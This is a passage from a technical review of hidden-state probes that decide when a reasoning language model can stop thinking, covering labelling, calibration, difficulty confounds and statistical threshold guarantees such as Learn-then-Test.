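Zhang and colleagues' labels are mostly positive for strong models on easy questions. A 32-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH were right 84% of the time, compared with 21% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Akgül and colleagues report mostly negative labels, especially for smaller models. Both groups use correctness labels, but Zhang and colleagues label only points where the model has just stated an answer, while Akgül and colleagues label every cue word, including a "hmm" before the model has started working on the problem.

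If 95% of the labels are negative, a probe that always predicts "continue" is 95% accurate and never stops anything. The usual correction is to weight the loss. With *n*₁ positive and *n*₀ negative examples, the loss is

−(1/*n*) Σ [*w*·*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], with *w* = *n*₀/*n*₁,

where *y* is the label and *p* the probe's score. If one example in five is positive, *w* is 4, and positives and negatives have equal total weight. Akgül, Nagle and their colleagues use this ratio. Zhang and colleagues multiply *w* by a further factor, α, which they tune. Liu and Wang use no weights, even though answers on GSM8K most often settled so late that only about a fifth of the sentences were positive.

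Weighting changes what the score means. If the true chance of a positive label at some state is *q*, the score that minimizes the weighted loss is

*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *w* = 4, a state with a 20% chance of being positive gets a score of 0.5, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.8. A higher true probability *q* still gives a higher score *p*, so the ideal ranking and its AUROC stay the same, but the score is no longer a calibrated probability. When most labels are positive, *w* is below 1 and the scores are too low. Setting α to 1/*w* cancels the weighting, and tuning α may have helped Zhang and colleagues keep calibration errors low despite a weighted loss. Anyone who uses the plain weights should choose the stopping threshold on separate calibration questions and should not read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance.

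Nagle and colleagues could not have relied on weights alone if they had marked only the token where the answer arrives as 1. On a 32,000-token trace, a probe that always outputs 0 would then be 99.997% accurate. They report that a probe fails to learn any stopping point from such labels. Marking every later token as 1 too gives the probe far more positive examples and lets it stop later if it misses the exact moment.

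### Errors and costs in labelling

Some models go on reasoning after the end-of-thinking token, so a forced answer can reflect reasoning the model had not done when it was cut off. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues trimmed numeric and multiple-choice answers to 200 characters in their evaluation, and Dong and colleagues kept only the first line. When Dong and colleagues repeated some of their forced answers in a separate run, 98.7–100% of the correctness labels stayed the same, so variation between runs adds little noise to the labels.

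The answer after full reasoning is noisier because researchers usually sample one complete trace per question, and another continuation from the same cut might have reached a different answer. Individual consistency labels will therefore sometimes be misleading, but with enough traces, the probe can learn the average outcome for similar states.

When a second model does the grading, its mistakes become part of the labels. Nagle and colleagues inspected 30 traces by hand and found a derivation before the labelled position in 29. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. This check can detect labels that come too early, but not those that come too late, because a restatement of the answer also has a derivation before it. Their other test, which shows that accuracy stays flat after the labelled position, can't detect late labels either, because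 accuracy would also stay flat if the answer had arrived much earlier. Late labels are less harmful than early ones, because they would make the probe waste tokens rather than return wrong answers.

Their procedure also drops a quarter of the traces, and these tend to be longer, with a median length of 5,691 tokens against 3,037 for the ones kept. Long traces contain more restatements and abandoned attempts, which makes the first arrival harder to find. The probe therefore learns from fewer of the long traces, where stopping early could save the most tokens.

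Forced answers take fairly little compute if the software can reuse its stored computation for the text before each cut. Dong and colleagues checked at up to 14 points per trace, which added 0.8–7.2% to the number of reasoning tokens. Checking after every sentence adds more. At ten tokens per forced answer, a 4,000-token trace with 200 sentences would need another 2,000 tokens. If the software had to process the earlier text again each time, it would also read about 400,000 tokens, although reading is much faster than generating.

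Searching for first arrivals takes a lot of computation. Nagle and colleagues generated about 110,800 traces in roughly three days on one GPU, but needed about a week on eight GPUs to label them, which is nearly 19 times as much computation. They estimate that the probe would save as much computation as was used to build it after about 200,000 requests, if each had a 16,000-token trace and the probe removed 30% of it. A large service would easily reach that number, but it is a lot for a research group that wants a probe for every new model.

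### When answers are hard to compare

All of these labels work best when answers are numbers or option letters. Even in mathematics, the same answer can be written in different ways, such as *x*² and *x*·*x*, so comparing answers requires a good parser or a grading model. Zhang and colleagues chose mathematics and logic because software can check the answers, and kept only the logic puzzles with a single correct answer.

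Code is harder to label because two functions can behave identically but share almost no lines, and a model may write a function piece by piece between comments, so the finished version never appears in the trace. Nagle and colleagues could label only 63.9% of their coding traces, compared with 77.9% on MATH. For correctness labels, running the code against tests would avoid comparing text. Consistency labels could use the same tests to compare two programs' outputs, but programs that agree on every test may still differ on other inputs.

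For an essay or a piece of advice, the final answer may not appear in the reasoning, which rules out first-arrival labels, as Nagle and colleagues acknowledge. Two forced essays will almost never match word for word, so a consistency label would need a grader to decide which differences matter. Novelty looks more promising because a step can be redundant even when the task has no right answer. But Wu and colleagues' version still depends on recognizing an attempt at a final answer, and they calibrate it with consistency labels. Their grading model also had difficulty judging novelty.

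## What the hidden states reveal about completion

A stopping probe is useful only if its score rises when the model has finished. Most published results, however, measure how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones across a whole test set. A probe could do that just by recognizing easy questions, but then its score would be the same at the start of a trace as at the end.

### Right and wrong answers

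Zhang and colleagues trained probes for six reasoning models on four datasets and tested each probe on new questions from its own dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version, it was over 0.9 on AIME, although that test had only 104 answers to 25 questions. In their summary, they report that every score was above 0.7, but the KnowLogic score was slightly lower.

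The probes' expected calibration error was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset, and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three. But a low calibration error doesn't make a probe useful. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had an error of only 0.03, yet it classified nearly every answer as correct, including almost all of the wrong ones. About 83% of the answers were correct, so a probe that gave every answer a score of 0.83 would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help decide where to stop.

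Zhang and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model as the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The chat model's probe did much worse on MATH than the reasoning model's, even when they tested the latter only on final answers. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to check itself. That may be right, but the two models also wrote different texts. A reasoning trace often contains several checks of the same answer, and the results of those checks are a strong clue to whether the answer is correct. The reasoning model also supplied about six labelled answers per question, while the chat model supplied one. Running the chat model over the reasoning model's traces and probing its hidden states would separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

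The same group tested whether hidden states predict an answer's correctness before the model states the answer. They labelled the hidden state at the end of each paragraph by whether the next answer in the trace was right. Probe accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower when the model was 10% of the way to the answer, 10 points lower at 50% and 5 points lower at 95%.

These figures are weaker than they look. The precision and recall reported for this model on MATH imply that about 70% of the test answers were correct, so labeling every answer correct would be about 70% accurate. The probe was 65% accurate at the first of those points and 69% accurate halfway. It may still have ranked answers better than chance, because training with a weighted loss doesn't maximize accuracy.

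The probe's predictions about the next answer may also have relied on whether the previous answer was correct. MATH traces contained about six answers each, and a model that is checking its work often repeats its last answer, so a signal about the previous answer would also predict the next one. Only the paragraphs before a trace's first answer would cleanly test whether the probe can predict correctness in advance.

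### Predicting which answer will come

Boppana and colleagues asked how early one can tell which of four options a model will choose. At each point in a trace they compared three predictions:

- An attention probe predicted the final choice from the hidden states so far.
- The model itself gave a forced answer.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour, or "N/A" if the text showed no preference. Its instructions told it not to solve the question.

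On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with high accuracy almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. In one MMLU trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to the eventual answer from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

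Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". To measure it, they compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. The difference in slope was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means that both improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions. Model size also mattered, as even the MMLU probe for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 distillation, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed near chance until the second half of the trace.

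The gap shows that the final choice was predictable before the text stated it, but not that the model had already decided. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a probe trained on a 2.6-billion-parameter model to predict which of three options an answer would give, using the first 48 tokens of reasoning. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the *right* option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17%. Most training answers were right, so the probe had apparently learned to predict the solution to the question instead of the outcome of a particular run.

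The same could be true of the MMLU probe, since DeepSeek-R1 gets most of those questions right. Sampling several traces per question and testing the probe where their answers differ would check this. There is some evidence that the probe follows the individual run. In a question about Python, it predicted an answer that holds for Python 2 until step 38, when the model's text identified the question as being about Python 3 and the probe's prediction changed with it.

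Boppana and colleagues also counted the turning points where a model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden insight. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large belief shifts is too strong, because the rate in the high-confidence traces was still about half the rate in the others. Easy questions probably produce both high confidence and little backtracking, so the difference doesn't show that one causes the other. The researchers also looked for changes in the probe's score within ten steps of a turning point, but the results varied by model and dataset.

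### How much of the score is difficulty?

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a linear probe applied after only four tokens of reasoning could predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a MATH problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. Next-token entropy and length together reached at most 0.59 at eight tokens. The model solved 85.1% of the 750 easy problems in the sample and 32.1% of the 750 hard ones.

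Balancing the sample doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation. With those success rates, a score that recorded only whether a problem came from the easy or the hard group would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, but problems within each group still differ in difficulty. Generation also stopped at 512 tokens, a limit that 566 of the 1,500 traces reached, so some answers marked wrong were probably unfinished.

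Four tokens are hardly enough to begin a solution, so most of the information the probe used there must have come from the question. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) probed two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. With equal numbers of solved and unsolved problems, the probe predicted success with 60–76.4% accuracy across three mathematics datasets. For Llama on olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the complete solution. If the probe were measuring the solution's correctness, accuracy should have risen as the model wrote it, so on this dataset its predictions seem to reflect how hard the question is for the model. But on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, accuracy rose from 60% to 69.4% for Llama and from 64.7% to 80.2% for Mistral.

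*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) confirms that such probes can detect problem difficulty. After removing the effect of trace length, the best linear probes on reasoning models' hidden states explained 22–37% of the variance in the difficulty of Codeforces programming problems.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) most directly challenges David's result. It closely reconstructed the early signal and found that the signal was no better than chance at distinguishing between traces of the same problem. In a preregistered test, summary features of the model's internal dynamics also added nothing detectable to a difficulty baseline, and a later search between 128 and 2,048 tokens found no point where they improved on it. Summary features may discard information that a probe on the full hidden state would keep. Still, the same-problem comparison is the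 right one for stopping, because a score that depends only on the question cannot be used to choose a stopping point within a trace.

### Wording, position and answers already written

Kirin ran a similar comparison on short logic questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for each token. An earlier version of the experiment read everything up to the line "FINAL ANSWER", on the assumption that the model had not answered before that line. A later audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore read only the first 48 tokens and kept only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

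The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer was right. The last column compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question.

| What the predictor used | First question set | Second, harder set | Same question, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.530 | — |
| Token probabilities and question features | — | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Weighted word and character counts | 0.641 | — | 0.75 |
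| Text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa model | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.72 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.74 |

On the first set, the hidden states seem to contain far more information than the token probabilities. On the second, adding simple facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of the proof, closes the gap. Combining these baselines with the hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for the gain (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero.

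Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, given the results in the same-question column, though these come from only 73 pairs. Word counts did as well as the hidden states on those pairs. The wrong answer came sooner in most of them, and the probe did well mainly in those, so it may have detected that the model was answering too early. On GSM8K, the probe picked the right answer in only 53% of same-question pairs, which is compatible with chance.

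By contrast, Afzal and colleagues had found that their hidden-state probe, applied before generation began, beat BERT, a small text classifier, on all three datasets for both models. DeBERTa is a stronger classifier than BERT, which may explain the difference, but its result on Kirin's first set is fragile. It dropped to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by its first stated conclusion instead of its last. If the text contains the same information as the hidden states, that weakens the claim that a probe reveals information missing from the text. It matters less for a stopping rule, because a separate text classifier would need extra computation.

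Position is another shortcut, especially for labels that switch from 0 to 1 during a trace. Suppose the answer arrives after 40 tokens in one 100-token trace and after 60 in another. Scoring every token by its position alone gives an AUROC of 0.98. Real traces vary much more in length and timing, but even there it can be hard for a probe to do better than a simple rule. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil and Belkhiter, 2026), no single probe found the step at which a trace went wrong more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the trace.

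Researchers can test for such shortcuts with a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A powerful probe may do well on both, and then its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the hidden states encode. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

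*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control rewards pure memorization and looks nothing like real language. A control for stopping probes should instead preserve the shortcut being tested for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies which hidden states help a model when researchers copy them from a reasoning chain into another run. Its control preserves position as a shortcut by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. A control probe can still learn that some positions succeed more often, but not which states at a given position succeed. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. The same shuffle would work for first-arrival labels.

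The best evidence that a stopping probe detects more than difficulty and position is its timing. On MATH-500, Nagle and colleagues' probe typically stopped within a few tokens of the answer appearing, which neither a fixed score per question nor a token count could do. The probe may be reacting to the written answer itself, but that is what it should detect for this label.

### Predicting success without having the answer

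A model may still need the rest of its reasoning even when its success can be predicted early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this by forcing two ordinary Qwen 2.5 models to answer partway through their reasoning on 200 GSM8K questions. Of the questions each model eventually got right, the 3-billion-parameter model could answer only 3.5% after the first reasoning step, and the 7-billion-parameter model only 4.1%. The smaller model's overall accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 27% after three and 56% after the full solution.

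This is compatible with the probing results, because one can recognize a question as easy without having worked out the answer. Afzal and colleagues predicted Llama's success on olympiad problems with 76.4% accuracy from its hidden states before it wrote anything, but when they stopped the model 30% of the way through, its answer matched the final one in only 21 of 100 cases. Forced answers can understate what a model has worked out, since only 57 matched even at 99% of the text, but they are the answers a stopping rule returns.

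The contrast with Boppana and colleagues' MMLU result probably comes from differences in the questions and the models. MMLU mostly tests recall, and DeepSeek-R1 is about a hundred times larger than Garcia's models. A GSM8K problem needs several calculations in sequence, and a small model can seldom do them all without writing out the steps.

### Do the models know when they are right?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it." Their evidence is the probe's accuracy and a stopping rule that shortens traces with little loss of accuracy, which is not enough to support that conclusion. Belinkov (2021) reviews the limits of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. The most important one here is that a probe shows what a classifier can extract, not what the model uses. Zhang and colleagues' probe learned from an answer key, and nothing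 required the model to combine the same numbers in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues probed the final-layer state of a token. The model computes later tokens from the layers below, so a pattern in the final-layer state affects the text only if it changes the probabilities of the next token. One could test this by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the state and checking whether the end-of-thinking token becomes more likely, or "wait" less likely, but Zhang and colleagues did not. Lower layers probably contain similar information that could affect later tokens, but testing that would require a separate intervention.

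Attempts to intervene have had mixed results. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the hidden states, and none consistently made the model more successful, though the tests were small. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) found that models partly encode their own correctness when a question interrupts their reasoning, but the interruption did not consistently lead them to correct their mistakes. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) altered how often models declined to answer by changing their internal activations. Shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. So models can act on a confidence signal, at least when they can abstain. It is not yet known whether the same signal influences when they stop reasoning.

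The phrase "fail to exploit" also assumes that the model should stop early. Ordinary training does little to reward stopping early, and an answer with an 85% chance of being right may be worth checking if extra tokens carry no penalty. Continuing to reason could then be a sensible use of the signal.

The shorter traces also do not prove that the probe recognized correct answers. Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with one that stopped every trace after the same number of answers, and found that theirs was more accurate for a similar number of tokens. A probe that detected only how difficult a question was could also have been more accurate than the fixed rule, by stopping at the first answer on easy questions and letting the model continue on hard ones.

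## Thresholds and statistical guarantees

The basic stopping loop ends the reasoning the first time the probe's score exceeds the threshold τ. Raising τ makes the rule less likely to stop early, but an operator can't tell from τ alone how many correct answers will be lost. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared several stopping signals in *Conformal Thinking* and found that the threshold for a given error rate varied widely between signals.

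### Smoothing the score

A single probe score is noisy, so many rules combine several, for example by averaging the last ten. If the errors in those scores are independent, the average's typical error is about three times smaller than a single score's (√10 ≈ 3.2).

The drawback of averaging is that it delays stopping. Suppose a 48-step trace reaches the answer at step 38, like the competition problem in Wu and colleagues' paper, and the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.98 at that step. With τ = 0.8, the plain rule stops at step 38 and skips the last ten steps. The ten-step average doesn't exceed 0.8 until step 45, so it skips only three.

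An exponential moving average reacts faster because it gives recent scores more weight. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) computes each new average as 0.3 times the latest score plus 0.7 times the previous average. In the same example, this average would exceed 0.8 at step 42.

Nagle and colleagues use a majority vote over ten tokens to decide when to stop. Suppose each prediction had an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm. A rule that stopped at the first positive prediction would stop by mistake within 100 tokens 99.4% of the time. With the vote, a mistaken stop requires at least six false alarms in a group of ten predictions, which would happen in any given group only about three times in a million. In practice, neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so errors come in runs and the vote helps less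 than it would if errors were independent.

### Many chances to stop too early

Even a small error rate adds up over a long trace. If a rule has a 5% chance of stopping wrongly at each of 20 independent decision points, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If errors at 20 decision points were independent, keeping the chance of at least one error at 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% at each point. Decision points in a real trace are not independent. If the probe erred at either all 20 points or none, a 5% error rate at each point would give a total of 5%. Real traces probably fall between these two cases.

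Calibrating a score over all decision points doesn't guarantee a stopping rule's error rate. Wang and colleagues remark that if a score equals the probability of being right, choosing a threshold amounts to choosing an error rate, but this holds only if the score is calibrated at the points where the rule stops. Suppose every trace has ten decision points with a score of 0.95. At the first, the answer is right in 80% of traces, and at each of the other nine it is right in 97%. Over all ten points, 95.3% of the answers are right, so the probe looks well calibrated. But the rule always stops at the first point, where 20% of the answers are wrong.

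A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the chance that the rule ever makes a bad stop during a trace, however many decision points the trace has.

### Lost-correct risk

Dong and colleagues run the complete stopping rule on a question and record one outcome. Let *F* be 1 if full reasoning gives the right answer, and let *C* be 1 if the stopping rule does. The loss is

*L* = 1 if *F* = 1 and *C* = 0, and *L* = 0 otherwise.

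A loss of 1 is a premature stop. The lost-correct risk *R*(τ) is the average loss over all the questions the service receives, which is the share of questions on which the rule with threshold τ stops prematurely. It also limits the fall in accuracy:

accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy of the rule = *R*(τ) − P(*F* = 0 and *C* = 1).

The last term counts the questions that the rule gains by stopping at a right answer that the model would later have changed to a wrong one. If a rule loses 40 questions in 1,000 and gains 15, its risk is 4% and accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points.

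The risk is a share of all questions, including those that full reasoning gets wrong. A 5% limit therefore lets the rule lose a larger share of the right answers when the model is less accurate. If the model gets 96% of the questions right with full reasoning, the rule may lose about one right answer in 19. If it gets 30% right, the rule may lose one in six. If it gets only 4% right, even a rule that never lets the model reason would meet the limit. On very hard questions, an operator should either set a lower limit or count losses as a share of the right answers.

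The choice of reference answer also matters. Dong and colleagues define *F* using the answer the model is forced to give at the end of the complete trace. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, that answer was right on 66.0% of the questions, while the model's own response after the trace was right on 79.0%. A limit on losses relative to the forced answer does not cover this 13-point difference. The choice matters little for the Qwen3 models, whose two accuracies differed by at most 2 points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

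### Learn-then-Test

An operator can't observe *R*(τ) directly, only the losses on a sample of questions. Learn-then-Test is a general statistical procedure that uses such a sample to choose τ so that the risk stays at or below a limit α with confidence 1 − δ. Schuster and colleagues had already used it for layer skipping, and Wu and Dong and their colleagues apply it to reasoning traces. With a probe, it works like this:

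1. The operator chooses α and δ, for example 5% each.
2. After training the probe, the researchers list the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest. Dong and colleagues take 101 quantiles of the scores on the training questions, so the list does not depend on the calibration set.
3. They apply the rule with the first threshold to *n* calibration questions and count the losses, *k*.
4. They calculate how likely a rule with a risk of exactly α would be to lose *k* questions or fewer:

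   P(Bin(*n*, α) ≤ *k*) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

5. If this probability is at most δ, the threshold passes and they test the next one down. At the first failure they stop, and they use the last threshold that passed.

If no threshold passes, the service falls back on full reasoning, which by definition loses nothing. Testing more thresholds requires no extra generation, because every test can use the same recorded traces.

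Suppose there are 250 calibration questions and the first five thresholds lose 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9 of them. A rule with a true risk of 5% would lose six or fewer only 3.1% of the time, so the first four thresholds pass. It would lose seven or fewer 6.5% of the time, which is too often for a threshold with seven losses to pass. The fifth threshold, with nine, therefore fails, and the service uses the fourth.

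Testing 101 thresholds separately, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, would give the procedure many chances to approve an unsafe one. Testing them in order and stopping at the first failure prevents this. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first one on the list whose true risk exceeds α, and the chance of that is at most δ. The chance of approving any unsafe threshold is therefore at most δ, however long the list is, and even if the risk doesn't rise steadily as τ falls. The disadvantage is that one unlucky failure near the top ends the search.

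### How many calibration questions it takes

A rule that loses no calibration questions at all can still fail the test if the sample is too small. With *k* = 0, the sum in step 4 has a single term, (1 − α)ⁿ. For a 5% risk limit at 95% confidence, the rule passes if

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The minimum is 59 questions, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510. A 1% risk limit would require 299. Larger samples leave room for some losses:

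| Calibration questions | Most losses allowed | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

It is sensible to use more than the minimum number of questions, because good rules often fail with so few. A rule with a true risk of 2% would pass about 30% of the time with 59 questions, 76% with 250 and 97% with 500.

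The table also shows why rules that pass tend to lose fewer answers than the limit allows. Dong and colleagues calibrated on 250 MATH-500 questions at a time, and with that many questions the test allows losses of up to 2.4%. On the other 250 questions, their forced-answer classifier was 2.4 and 2.5 points less accurate than full reasoning for the two Qwen3 models, about half the 5% risk limit.

To choose between several kinds of rule, researchers need a separate list for each kind and have to divide δ among the lists. With two lists, the minimum rises from 59 questions to 72. Dividing δ can reduce token savings when data is scarce. On GPQA-Diamond, which left only 99 questions for calibration, the forced-answer classifier saved 19.2% of Qwen3-32B's tokens when Dong and colleagues tested it alone. When they let the procedure choose between this classifier and a static budget, the savings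 fell to 7.6%. With δ split in two, a rule could no longer pass the test with even one loss, which probably explains most of the drop.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the questions served later are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that any randomness in generating one trace is independent of the others. If the workload changes, the operator has to recalibrate. The confidence level refers to the choice of calibration questions. If many operators each drew their own sample, at most 5% of them would get a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit.

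The limit also applies only to the average over all questions. If a tenth of a service's questions are about law, a rule could lose 40% of those and no others, and its risk would be only 4%. An operator who cares about a particular kind of question needs a separate calibration set for it.

### Departures from the standard form

Wu and colleagues describe the same search from cautious to bold thresholds, but their printed definitions differ from the standard form in three ways. First, they call a threshold valid when the test fails to reject the hypothesis that the risk is too high, whereas the standard form requires the test to reject it. This is probably a slip, because their step-by-step instructions follow the standard form.

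Second, their binomial formula uses the error level δ where it should use the risk limit α, so the risk limit never enters the calculation. This makes no difference if the two are equal. But with a 5% risk limit and a 10% error level, the printed formula would pass a rule that lost five of 100 calibration questions, while the standard formula allows only one loss.

The third difference is in the risk itself. Instead of a yes-or-no loss, Wu and colleagues use the distance between the probe's score and its label. For the consistency label, a stop with score *p* costs 1 − *p* if the answer matches the final one, and *p* if it doesn't. Suppose 100 traces all stop at a score of 0.9 and five of the answers don't match. The average cost is then

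(95 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.14,

although only 5% of the answers changed.

A limit on this average loss still limits how many answers change. Every stop that changes the answer has a loss of at least τ, so the share of such stops is at most the average loss divided by τ, or 16% in the example with τ = 0.9. Every premature stop changes the answer, so the lost-correct risk can't exceed this limit either. But the limit is loose, and the binomial test is exact only for losses of 0 or 1. The standard yes-or-no loss avoids both problems and is easier to interpret.

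### A conformal rule at cue words

The probe that stops only at "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively" uses conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of plausible labels. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the set contains the true label with a chosen frequency *c*, such as 95%.

As printed, the stopping rule uses only the calibration cues at which the forced answer was right. It computes 1 − *p* for each of these cues and sets the threshold *q* so that a share *c* of these values are at or below it. At a new cue, generation stops if 1 − *p* ≤ *q*.

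This limits how many safe exits the rule misses, but not how many of its exits are wrong, because the cutoff is calculated only from cues with right answers. Suppose the forced answer is right at 300 of 1,000 cues, and 285 of these, or 95%, score at least 0.3. The rule then stops at any score of 0.3 or more. If 70 of the 700 wrong cues also score that high, 70 of the 355 possible stops are wrong, or about one in five. Raising the confidence level *c* to 99% would lower the cutoff further and produce more stops.

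The published experiments show the opposite. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the rule removed 57.6% of the tokens at 70% confidence but only 13.9% at 97%. The worked examples don't fit the printed rule either. In one, the probe scores two early cues at 0.03 and 0.06, and both labels, "right" and "wrong", remain in the set. The printed rule would stop generation there because the set contains "right", but generation continues until "right" is the only label left. The experiments therefore probably used the rule shown in the examples, and the mistake is in the formula.

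The rule in the examples can limit wrong stops if its threshold accounts for the wrong cues. But the limit would still apply to the share of cues rather than the share of traces. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of all cues could be wrong stops. If each trace had eight cues, up to 40% of traces could contain a wrong stop. Choosing the same probe's threshold with Learn-then-Test could provide a guarantee for whole traces.

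### A second threshold for giving up

A rule that stops only at high scores saves no computation on questions where the score never gets high. Wang and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. The software stops and returns the current answer when the score reaches the upper threshold, and abandons the question when the score falls to the lower one. The score can come from a probe, from the model's confidence in a forced answer, or from other signals.

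A constant lower threshold would catch only traces whose score falls. Theirs rises during the trace, so the score has to keep improving:

lower threshold = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(*t* − *sB*))).

Here *t* is the number of tokens so far, *B* is the maximum, *l* and *u* are the threshold's lowest and highest values, *s* sets the midpoint, and *c* sets the steepness. With *B* = 10,000, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.001, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace whose score stays at 0.3 would continue until about 4,300 tokens.

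Each threshold has its own loss. For the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the rule stops and returns a wrong answer, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. This is stricter than lost-correct risk, because a rule could exceed the limit without losing any right answers if it stopped early on questions that full reasoning would also get wrong.

The loss for giving up is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model's answer would have been right. If the software gives up with ten steps left and the answer would have been right at four of them, the loss is 0.4. This can understate the damage. If the answer would have been right only at the last step, the user loses a right answer but the loss is just 0.1. A 5% limit on this risk could in principle allow the rule to give up on half of all questions in this way.

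To allow for chance, Wang and colleagues add a margin to the average loss on *n* validation questions and require

average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)) ≤ risk limit.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1 but makes the margin much wider than necessary when losses are rare. At 95% confidence, the margin for 50 questions is 17 percentage points, so no rule could meet a lower limit, even with no losses. Meeting a 5% limit with no losses would require 600 questions, but for the yes-or-no loss at the upper threshold, the exact binomial test would require only 59.

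The margin is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues search many combinations of thresholds and signals and take the most efficient one that meets the limit. They acknowledge that a strict guarantee would divide δ by the number of combinations, but use the simpler margin. With 400 combinations and 50 questions, dividing δ would raise the margin from 0.17 to 0.30. They also assume that the risk only rises or only falls as each threshold increases, which Learn-then-Test doesn't require.

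Their experiments suggest that the cautious margin makes up for this in practice. They tested Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using 40 random validation sets of 50 questions each. The risk on the test questions consistently stayed below the limit with the margin, but often exceeded the limit without it, especially for giving up.

Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first and then the lower one. They warn that the lower threshold could break the upper one's guarantee if it made the system give up on proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. This can happen if the error rate is a share of the questions the system answers, because giving up leaves fewer answered questions. It can't happen with the loss as they first define it, averaged over all questions, because giving up never adds wrong answers.

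### Betting instead of calibrating

Lee and colleagues dispense with the calibration set. Their method uses an e-process, which works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and at each step bets that the stopping signal will be above its own recent average. With *E*ₜ for the wealth after step *t*, *b*ₜ for the bet and *g*ₜ for the gain,

*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *b*ₜ*g*ₜ).

The gain is the current signal minus its slow moving average, so it is positive when the signal is rising. The gambler bets a fraction of their wealth, between 0 and ½. This fraction depends only on earlier gains and is larger if they were mostly positive.

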